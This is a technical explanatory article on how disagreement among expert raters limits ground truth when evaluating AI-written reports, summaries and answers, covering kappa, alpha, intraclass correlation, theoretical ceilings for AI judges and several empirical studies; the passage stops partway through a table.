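# Expert disagreement as a limit on ground truth for open-ended AI work

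## Open-ended work, reference standards and measures of agreement

In AI evaluation, expert disagreement is the extent to which qualified people who independently judge the same piece of work differ on its quality. Language models now write research reports, summaries, business documents and code changes. Most of this work has no answer key, so researchers and developers ask experts to judge it. The experts' verdicts become the standard for evaluating the model that did the work, other models that grade it, and non-experts who try to check it. When experts disagree, that standard is uncertain, and even a judge who always knew which work was better would get less than a perfect score.

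*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses the example of a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One report forecasts total demand under three scenarios and finds that the result is sensitive to assumptions about income and consumption. Another says little about total market size and groups older people by age, income and living arrangement. Those who live alone, for example, may need home care and deliveries, while active retirees may spend on travel. Both reports fulfil the request. Two experienced market analysts could well prefer different reports, perhaps because one usually sizes investments and the other plans products, and neither would be wrong.

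Researchers often find splits like this when they count them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three raters independently choose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Lv and colleagues call their 16 raters experts because each had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically, but the raters were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the reports they compared.

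### Reference standards and sandwiching

An open-ended work product can be good in many ways and has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is right or wrong whoever marks it. A market report, for example, can be thorough but hard to use, or short and exactly what the reader needed, so the person marking it has to decide how much each quality counts.

To score a judge on open-ended work, researchers need a reference standard, a set of judgments that stands in for the truth about quality. It may be one expert's verdict, a majority vote, or a ruling reached after discussion. Lv and colleagues used a majority vote, so their labels alone don't show whether the raters split two to one on a pair of reports or all three agreed.

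Sandwiching depends on a reference standard more than most experiments do. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. As Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how far the non-experts succeeded. Because the non-experts cannot be sure their decisions were right, the researchers need the experts' assessment to catch the errors.

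In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could check responses against an answer key instead of asking experts. Open-ended work has no such key. If the task is to get sound medical advice from a model (an example from Cotra), someone has to judge whether the advice is sound. If two physicians would judge it differently, the result depends partly on which physician the researchers hired.

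### Percent agreement and the kappa family

The simplest measure of expert agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With three or more raters, researchers usually average over every pair. A two-to-one split still contains one pair who agree, so pairwise agreement in the study by Lv and colleagues, at 71.4%, is higher than the share of unanimous verdicts.

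Percent agreement makes no allowance for luck. Two people who toss a coin to choose between reports will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement two raters would reach if each gave A and B verdicts in their usual proportions but without reading anything. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

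Suppose two experts compare 100 pairs of reports. Each prefers report A in 80 pairs, and they agree on 74.

| | Expert 2 prefers A | Expert 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 prefers A | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Expert 1 prefers B | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance alone, both experts would choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The experts' agreement exceeded chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 32. The row for B shows how weak this agreement is. Expert 1 preferred B in 20 pairs, and Expert 2 agreed in only 7 of them, or 35%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

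Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that match on an item, averaged over items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all verdicts. The same people need not rate every item, so the measure suits studies like that of Lv and colleagues, who rotated raters across the pairs they rated.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

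alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Its advantage is that it works with missing ratings and any number of raters, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale counts less than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and plain labels, its value is close to kappa. For the table above, it is also 0.19.

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

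intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

In this form, the intraclass correlation gives single-rater reliability, the share of the variation in one expert's scores that reflects real differences between items. If one expert gives three reports 3, 5 and 7 points and a more generous colleague gives them 5, 7 and 9, percent agreement is zero, although they rank the reports identically. The variance between items is 4, the variance between raters is 2 and there is no residual variance, so the correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. Another version of the measure ignores differences in generosity and would give 1. Both versions have the same name, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which one they used.

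### Skewed items

The low kappa in the worked example comes partly from the experts and partly from the items. If each expert had preferred A in 50 pairs and B in 50, and they had still agreed on 74, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.48. In a skewed set, where most verdicts fall on one side, two raters who mostly choose A will agree on most pairs by chance alone. Kappa discounts these chance agreements, which percent agreement counts in full. Each disagreement also lowers kappa more when the set is skewed. One more disagreement in a hundred lowers it by about 0.03 in the skewed set and 0.02 in the balanced one.

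Skew can also depend solely on how the reports are labelled. Suppose that A in the example is always the report from the same AI system, and that this system's report is generally the better one. Randomly shuffling the labels, so that this system's report is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, raises kappa to about 0.48 without changing any expert's verdict. Both figures are correct. The 0.19 measures whether the experts agree on which pairs are exceptions to the system's general lead, while the 0.48 also reflects their agreement that the system leads.

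Lv and colleagues shuffled their reports in this way, so chance agreement in a forced choice between two reports is about one half. Their observed agreement of 71.4% then gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, exactly the Fleiss' kappa they obtained. The worked example has slightly higher agreement, at 74%, but a kappa of only 0.19.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides an extreme case from tests of 21 AI judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of a human. One of its three benchmarks, RewardBench, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and the standard set-up for this kind of test always puts the better response in position A. With that ordering, the formula for kappa necessarily gives every judge a score of 0.000. If the right answer is always A, a judge that picks A in 95% of pairs is right in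 95% of them, but a judge that picked A equally often without reading the responses would be right just as often, so observed and chance agreement are equal. After Norman and colleagues randomised the positions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness, because it falls when the items are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. If the variance from raters and leftover noise together is 1, and the variance between items is 4, the correlation is 0.80. If the same raters score reports that are nearly alike, with a variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.20.

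### From exact match to kappa for AI judges

People who test AI judges mostly use exact match, also called percent agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict as the human reference. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges in March and April 2026 and computed both exact match and Cohen's kappa. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of answers to open-ended chat questions with 2,391 expert comparisons, every judge scored lower on kappa than on exact match, by 33.8 to 41.3 points (mean 38.6). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on kappa, scored 0.849 on exact match and 0.511 on kappa, while GPT-5.4-mini, the worst, scored 0.788 and 0.376.

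Norman and colleagues put the gap down to the correction for chance, but the correction is too small to explain it. Verdicts on MT-Bench can be A, B or a tie, and they take chance agreement to be about one third. At that level an exact match of 0.849 would become a kappa of 0.77. To bring it down to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, which would need a heavily skewed set, and they describe the set as balanced. (They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The reverse is true, as the worked example shows.)

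Ties probably account for much of the difference. Exact match in this study leaves out every item that the human called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. A judge that names a winner on those items would therefore lower its kappa without changing its exact match. The RewardBench results support this explanation. The human labels there contain no ties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.912 that the kappa formula gives when chance agreement is one half.

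Readers therefore cannot use the drop of 33 to 41 points to convert scores for other judges or benchmarks. It is still a good reason to distrust an agreement figure reported alone, since "85% agreement with experts" and a kappa of about 0.5 can describe the same judge on the same benchmark.

### Why figures from different studies cannot be ranked

The rule for handling ties can change the measured agreement even when the experts stay the same. In an invented example, two experts compare 100 pairs and may call a tie. On 60 pairs both name a winner, and they name the same one in 51. On the other 40 at least one of them calls a tie, and in 10 of these both do. A researcher who drops the ties will report 85% agreement (51 of 60), while one who treats a tie as a third verdict will report 61% (61 of 100). If the experts had been forced to choose, and had matched on half of the 40 doubtful pairs,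 the figure would have been 71%.

The choice of items matters as much. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports and kept the two best for each query, because comparing a strong report with a poor one would have taught their system little. This makes agreement harder to reach. But their raters first had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, which probably raised agreement. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. Norman and colleagues found that the ranking of AI judges changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness rather than preference.

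Three figures for agreement on AI-written research reports are not directly comparable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who judged the same pair of reports agreed 58% of the time, a figure based on 10 pairs. Lv and colleagues found 71.4% agreement on 5,651 pairs, which were filtered for quality and judged without the option of a tie. Wu and colleagues measured agreement between an automated evaluator and humans, rather than between experts. The evaluator matched 86.25% of 80 human preferences, with a kappa of 0.746. Ties were allowed, and the pairs were chosen to include small, medium and large differences in machine score. Because of these differences, the three figures don't establish that expert agreement ranges from poor to very good, or that it is improving.

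Comparisons of agreement rates are more reliable within one study, provided that the items and the rules are the same for everyone. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time on the same 10 pairs. Because there were so few pairs, the 95% interval around the judge's figure is wide, from 54% to 80%, so it is unclear whether the judge really agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another.

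## Theory: how expert disagreement limits a measurable score

An AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Many researchers nonetheless treat agreement between human raters as the highest score a machine can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal articles, university lectures and slides by a standard textbook's authors, although an earlier review had counted 20 systems that exceeded the supposed limit. The belief can lead researchers to spend money on new data when existing data is still useful. Richie and colleagues cite SimLex-999, a 2015 dataset of word-similarity ratings, whose creators collected new ratings partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on older datasets.

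Two experts can disagree because either one made a mistake. When a perfect judge disagrees with an expert, only the expert can be wrong, so a perfect judge should match experts more often than experts match each other. Test theory gives a way to calculate the size of this difference.

### The classical model

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, splits every score into two parts:

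observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a report would get from all experts of the relevant kind. The error is whatever moves one expert's score away from that average, such as fatigue, a missed paragraph or an unusual taste. The model assumes that errors average to zero and that each expert's error is unrelated to the true score and to other experts' errors on the same report.

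Suppose the true scores of a set of reports have a variance of 4, and each expert's errors also have a variance of 4. Single-rater reliability is then 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. If the reference standard is the average of two experts' scores, their errors partly cancel and the error variance halves, so reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. Adding more experts raises it further.

A perfect judge gives every report its true score. To find its correlation with the reference, divide the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. The reference is the true score plus an unrelated error, so the covariance is simply the variance of the true scores. The correlation is therefore the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the reference, which gives

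perfect-judge ceiling = √(reliability of the reference)

Now replace the perfect judge with one more expert, who was not on the panel. The covariance stays the same, but this expert's scores vary more than the true scores do because they contain errors of their own. The result is

expert-level mark = √(single-rater reliability × reliability of the reference)

In the example, two individual experts correlate at only 0.50, the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82, and the expert-level mark is √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. An AI judge that correlates with the reference at 0.65 has therefore done better than an expert would, but is still well below the ceiling.

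Both formulas are cases of a more general one, which psychologists call the attenuation formula:

measured correlation = correlation with the true score × √(reliability of the reference)

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how close a judge is to the true score. In the example, a measured 0.65 corresponds to 0.65 / 0.82, or about 0.8. This estimate is valid only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the errors in the reference.

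### A test on essay scores

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives both limits for programs that grade student essays. Researchers usually evaluate these programs with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. This measure is lower for a program that ranks essays correctly but grades them too generously, so Uto assumed that the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference scores. Weighted kappa then almost equals the correlation, and the formulas above apply to it directly.

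To check the formulas, Uto simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10. Two simulated raters scored each essay with random errors, and the rounded average of their scores served as the reference. The simulation ran 100 times at each of five noise levels. Results for four of those levels are shown here, with all scores as weighted kappas.

| Standard deviation of a rater's errors | Perfect predictor, measured | Perfect-judge ceiling, estimated | Expert-level mark, estimated | Agreement between the two raters |
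|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2.0 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3.0 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

At the highest noise level, a program that knew every true score got 0.797, while the two raters agreed with each other at only 0.482. Uto's estimate of the ceiling, calculated from the raters' scores alone, was never more than 0.011 from the program's measured score. Agreement between raters is far too low to use as the ceiling when the raters are noisy, although the choice of measure makes little difference when they are careful.

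ELLIPSE, a set of real essays by English learners with two raters each, gives almost exactly the figures in the worked example. Averaged across six traits, agreement between raters was 0.501, the expert-level mark was 0.577 and the ceiling was 0.816. A standard language model that Uto trained on the essays correlated with the reference at 0.571. Its correlation with the true scores is about 0.70 by the attenuation formula, and a single human rater's is about 0.71. A stronger published system reached 0.717, or about 0.88 after the same correction, but its developers split the data differently, so the comparison is approximate.

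### Choosing between two reports

Many evaluations of open-ended work ask for a choice instead of a score. Suppose that one report in each pair is really better, and that each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the other experts. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, on the assumption that experts do better than chance, gives

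p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

At the 71% agreement that Lv and colleagues found, p is 82.4%. Two raters can therefore disagree on almost three pairs in ten while each is right on more than four in five, because a mistake by either one is enough to cause a disagreement. The square root here is another form of the one in the classical model, because 2A − 1 equals kappa when chance agreement is one half.

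A perfect judge matches one such expert 82% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.918

So a perfect judge matches the majority 92% of the time. Another expert matches the majority 77% of the time, because both are right 75.6% of the time (0.824 × 0.918) and both are wrong 1.4% of the time (0.176 × 0.082).

Suppose an AI judge matches the majority of three experts on 80% of pairs. If its errors are independent of the experts', the figures above imply that it picks the better report about 86% of the time, which would make it slightly more accurate than one expert. The 20% disagreement would then overstate its error rate. The score would also understate improvement, since ten more points of accuracy would add only about eight to it.

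### The simulations by Richie and colleagues

Richie and colleagues tested whether a model can exceed human agreement when trained only on the humans' own noisy labels. In their first experiment, two simulated annotators gave each item one of two labels. The probability of each label depended on a single number attached to the item, so some items were fairly clear and others were close to a coin toss. A simple statistical classifier learned from 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, then labelled 100 new items that both annotators had also labelled.

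Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35. The classifier did better because it always chose the more likely label for a borderline item, while the annotators chose at random. The square-root formula gives a ceiling of √0.16 = 0.40, slightly above the classifier's score, because the formula assumes that all items are equally hard and these were not.

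The second experiment made the conditions less favourable to the classifier. Annotators could have different thresholds for giving a label, the classifier could lack information that the annotators used, and its choices could be random like theirs. The classifier still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions. In all eight exceptions it lacked information, and in seven of them it also chose at random. Different thresholds widened its lead, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

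Expert agreement therefore doesn't cap a model's score, but it does help predict it. Across the runs of the first experiment, the classifier tended to score higher when the annotators agreed more (r = 0.48). The simulations don't show that any real AI judge is good enough to beat human agreement, because the classifier had exactly the right form for the data in the first experiment and was at only a mild disadvantage in most of the second.

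### Leave-one-out and intraclass estimates

Researchers with several ratings per item usually estimate a "human ceiling" in one of two ways. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) used both in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked 304 people in the United States how strongly phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" go with women, men or non-binary people, and compared the average ratings with those of 16 language models.

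The leave-one-out estimate correlates each rater's scores with the average of all the other raters, then averages the results. It measures how well a typical person predicts the rest of the group, so it is an estimate of the expert-level mark. The intraclass estimate is the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings, which is the perfect-judge ceiling. (The square root is easy to forget, and without it the ceiling comes out too low.)

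The two estimates can be far apart. If single-rater reliability is 0.50 and each item has 16 ratings, about as many as Wan and colleagues collected, the leave-one-out estimate is 0.68 and the intraclass estimate is 0.97. With only two raters, the leave-one-out estimate is the correlation between them. Wan and colleagues call both figures ceilings, but several of their language models exceeded the leave-one-out figure because they predicted the average rating better than a typical rater did.

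When measuring how often an expert agrees with the majority, it is essential to exclude her own vote from that majority. In the example with three experts choosing between reports, an outside expert matches the majority 77% of the time, but one of the three matches it 86% of the time because her own vote helped to decide it. Comparing an AI judge with the 86% figure would make the judge look worse than an expert when it was just as good.

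The opposite mistake is to compare an AI judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for 168 images scored by four people and an AI judge. The judge's weighted kappa with the four-person majority was 0.729, higher than for any pair of people. Part of that lead arises because a majority is less noisy than one person. It is fairer to compare the judge's correlation with the average of all four people, 0.698, to each person's correlation with the average of the other three, 0.587 to 0.657.

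Even there the judge has a small advantage, because an average of four is more reliable than an average of three. If the average weighted kappa between two people (0.531) is used as single-rater reliability, the classical model gives a human mark of about 0.66 against all four and a ceiling of about 0.90. The judge was thus at least roughly as good as one more person and had a lot of room to improve, though its lead of 0.04 is no larger than the sampling error expected with 168 images.

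### Items that differ in difficulty

The calculation for pairs of reports assumed that experts have the same chance of being right on every pair. Suppose instead that every expert is right on 42% of pairs because the better report is obvious, while on the other 58% it is so hard to identify that experts guess at random. Two experts would still agree on 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71% of pairs.

| Who is compared with what | All pairs equally hard | 42% obvious, 58% coin tosses |
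|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge with one expert | 82% | 71% |
| Perfect judge with a majority of three | 92% | 71% |
| One more expert with one expert | 71% | 71% |
| One more expert with a majority of three | 77% | 71% |

In the right-hand column, expert agreement does set the ceiling on a judge's score. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because if each of three votes is 50/50, so is the majority. A perfect judge and an ordinary expert also get the same score, so we can't use this reference to tell them apart.

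Real sets of reports probably lie in between. As long as experts are right at least half the time on every pair, 71% agreement means a perfect judge will match one expert on 71% to 82% of pairs, and the majority of three experts on 71% to 92%. Three raters per pair are too few to narrow these ranges, because with two options they either all agree or split two to one, and the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often each happens. It takes at least four raters per pair to see whether the disagreement is concentrated on some pairs.

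### Expected accuracy when the reference is uncertain

*The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, January 2026), later revised as *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, builds a theory around such hard items. Its reference answer is the majority vote. If three of five doctors see a disease on an X-ray, the researchers assume that another doctor has a 3/5 probability of agreeing with the majority. An expert's expected accuracy is then the average share of the vote that went to the majority answer.

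On a set where that share is 60%, an expert who labels 100 items has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80. If the share is 90%, the chance of scoring at least 80 rises to 99%. Someone who labels at random between two options scores about 50% on either set, so the gap between the expert and the random labeller is 40 percentage points on the 90% set and 10 on the 60% set. The gap disappears when experts are evenly split. For example, if two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, a coin toss between their answers will always match one of them.

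Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. Five radiologists had supplied the reference votes for each X-ray, and three others had read the same images separately. The three others averaged 0.63 accuracy on findings where the five split three to two, close to the expected 0.60, and 0.95 on unanimous findings. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the three radiologists had no part in the reference. For mammograms and a set of language tasks, no outside experts were available, so Elangovan and colleagues drew the "expert" answers from the reference votes, which makes those answers match the predictions by construction.

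The task of spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, shows what can happen to a comparison between experts and a model.

| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3 scored 26 points below the radiologists on the unanimous cases, but someone who saw only the divided cases could conclude that it was nearly as good as a radiologist. The gap is still visible in the overall figures here, because the radiologists agreed on most of the X-rays. For enlarged hearts the overall scores were much closer, at 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3 on F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right. On unanimous cases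 the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, but this is weak evidence because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays where experts disagreed, but Gemini 3 was clearly ahead on those where they were unanimous.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report results separately for each level of expert agreement. In the January version, they call this critical when overall performance falls below 80%. In the revised version, they keep 80% as a guide for yes/no tasks but add that the right threshold depends on the number of possible labels, the number of items and how common each label is. In that version they also ask researchers to state how many experts judged each item and how many items fall at each level of agreement.

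The advice is sound, with two reservations. First, small panels can be unanimous by chance. Three experts choosing at random between two reports will all agree a quarter of the time, so a "high-agreement" group selected by three votes may contain many pairs on which experts have no shared opinion. With five experts, the figure is about 6%. Second, a judge's score on clear items doesn't show how well it handles difficult ones, which may be the reason people want expert judgment on open-ended work at all.

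Elangovan and colleagues also go too far when they write that, on items with a 60% majority, expected accuracy is 60% for humans and machines alike. That figure describes a judge who votes like one more expert. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would give a certain answer. A majority of a five-radiologist panel will choose that answer 68% of the time, so a model that always gives it will match the panel equally often. One more radiologist will match the panel only 54% of the time. Expected accuracy therefore approximates the expert-level mark rather than a ceiling, which is consistent with the finding by Richie and colleagues that a model can exceed human agreement.

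### Errors that experts share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Experts often have the same training and read the same text, so the same things can mislead them. For example, in 10% of pairs the worse report might contain a convincing but invented statistic that no expert checks and that leads every expert to vote for that report. The experts would then agree perfectly on those pairs and be wrong every time.

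If experts are fooled by the same invented statistics and their overall agreement is still 71%, their accuracy is only 72%, compared with 82% when errors are independent. A perfect judge will then match a majority of three experts on 80% of pairs instead of 92%. But a judge that is fooled by the same statistics and is right about everything else will match the majority on 90%. The flawed judge therefore scores higher than the perfect one, and adding experts won't fix this because they would all make the same mistake. Uto similarly warns that the true ceiling may be lower than the formula indicates if raters share biases. This matters particularly for AI judges, because many have learned from human preferences and may have picked up the same biases.

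Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a limit on accuracy that holds even when experts share some errors. They assume only that an expert is at least as likely to be right on items that another expert gets right as on items in general. Two experts with accuracy p are then both right on at least p² of the items, and they agree whenever both are right. So p² can't exceed the agreement rate A, and average accuracy can't exceed √A. For 71% agreement the limit is 84%, only slightly above the 82.4% that independence gives. Real accuracy can be far below this limit when experts share errors.

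In the same paper, Xu and colleagues use this limit to compare models with the average human annotator. They treat a model's agreement with the combined human labels as a minimum for its true accuracy, and check whether that minimum is higher than the humans' maximum. On SNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated human maximum was 87.9%, and the best model in the comparison matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. They conclude that models that score above the human maximum are probably more accurate than the average annotator.

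That conclusion also assumes that when the combined human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to give the same wrong one. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on two tasks with known answers, in which people and models had to name the most common colour or shape in an image. But their models for those tasks had learned from computer-generated images, so they couldn't copy human mistakes the way a model trained on human labels could. The tests therefore don't show whether the assumption holds for the language benchmarks.

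### When there is no single true quality

Open-ended work may have no true quality for experts to get wrong, as with the two market analysts and their reports on Japan's elderly consumers. Plank (2022) criticises the usual practice of treating differences between raters as noise around one correct label in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. Deciding whether a given disagreement is an error requires evidence about its causes, which agreement rates alone don't provide.

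The classical model still applies here because it defines the true score as the average opinion of a group of experts. A judge is then "perfect" if it predicts this average, even without any deeper measure of quality. If 60% of analysts would prefer the report with the demand forecast, the best a judge can do is choose that report every time, which will match a randomly chosen analyst 60% of the time.

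Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applies this idea to texts that people have labelled by emotion. If the reference for a text is the label chosen by one random person, the lowest possible error is 1 minus the share of people who would choose the most common label. Inoshita points out that this limit holds only for a particular group of people, set of instructions, context and list of labels. Panels of product planners and investors might differ in both their most common answer and their limit.

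This limit is also hard to estimate from a few ratings. If people are evenly split between two labels, the true share of the most common label is 50%. But among any three people, one label always gets at least two votes, and the winning label gets 75% of the votes on average. A researcher who takes the votes at face value will believe that a judge could reach 75%.

Statistical corrections help, but different methods give different results. GoEmotions, the main dataset in Inoshita's study, has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Depending on the estimation method, the share of a typical classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, to 103%, which would mean the classifier had already passed the limit. After also allowing for annotators' mistakes, Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

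## Repeated ratings of AI summaries and long-form answers

Every ceiling in the previous section is based on repeated ratings, in which several people independently judge the same item. Because experts are expensive, studies of summaries and long answers usually have only two or three raters per item, and sometimes only a few dozen items. The results show how much the raters' verdicts vary, but not who is right when experts disagree.

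### Summaries

In 2020, OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using the choices of paid labellers who picked the better of two summaries (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020). To check the labels, the researchers made some of the same comparisons themselves. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so trained labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

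Agreement between labellers and researchers varied widely around those averages, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the easiest were between a summary from an early model and one by the person who wrote the post.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) compared experts with crowd workers on 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts initially agreed slightly less (an alpha of 0.41) than the crowd workers did (0.49). The experts then reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their alpha rose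 to 0.71. They could see one another's earlier scores during this review, so 0.41 is a better guide than 0.71 to how closely experts agree when they work alone.

Repeating this with professional summaries would take far longer. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) write in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* that a proficient lawyer needs over 10 hours to summarise a complex court case. Their benchmark compares each AI summary of a case with a single human-written one, using a checklist of 26 items such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, applied the checklist and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 for legal summaries and 0.87 for clinical notes. Two lawyers might still put different facts into a summary of the same case, and the AI summary's score would then depend on which lawyer wrote the reference.

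### Thirteen experts and 140 pairs of answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) recorded experts' reasons as well as their votes on longer answers. They took questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history, and hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. Most of the 35 candidates who took part in a paid trial either didn't qualify or didn't want to continue.

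Each expert read two answers to a question and chose the better one, with no ties allowed. The expert also noted whether the choice was difficult and explained it in a paragraph. The whole task took 15 to 30 minutes per question. In 75 of the 140 pairs, one answer came from GPT-3 and the other was a highly upvoted Reddit comment. In the other 65, both answers came from Reddit and one had more upvotes.

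| Field | Experts | Pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry, law, technology | 1 each | 20 each | – |

Three fields had one expert each, so the 260 judgments include repeated ratings of only 80 pairs. Two experts agreed on those pairs 80% of the time. Twenty pairs per field are too few to rank the fields by agreement. With two raters, a kappa of 0.40 on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.2, so economics might well have matched history in another sample. Experts agreed more when both answers came from Reddit than when one came from GPT-3.

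Xu, Song and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 by crowd workers who had rated answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. In both groups, ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality. The two groups had rated answers to different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

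Experts also weighed these qualities differently, so two of them could agree on every fact and still prefer different answers. One question was how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to ocean waves that meet and combine. A physicist who put accuracy first rejected this answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Another physicist, who put clarity first, preferred it because the image made the idea easy to grasp.

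Experts can also choose the same answer for different reasons, which an agreement rate still counts as a full match. Two biologists preferred the same answer to a question about how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. One thought both answers gave almost the same information but the winner had a clearer example. The other thought the losing answer lacked detail and failed to distinguish between men and women.

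Experts with arbitrary preferences would agree on about half of the pairs, and these experts agreed on 80%, so Xu, Song and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an overall score for a long answer isn't meaningful. The explanations do support a weaker claim, that at least some of the disagreement on the other 20% reflects different priorities rather than mistakes. We can't tell how much from the votes alone, because when three historians split two to one, the dissenter may have different tastes or may have noticed a factual error that the other two missed.

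### A larger study in the same seven fields

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did a similar study with a stronger model and more questions. Three experts in each of seven fields compared answers from Reddit and GPT-4, across a total of 698 pairs. They also marked passages they thought were wrong, irrelevant, incomplete or unhelpful. The researchers measured agreement on about 15% of the pairs, or only 13 to 17 per field.

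| Field | Preferred GPT-4 | Krippendorff's alpha | Implied percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |
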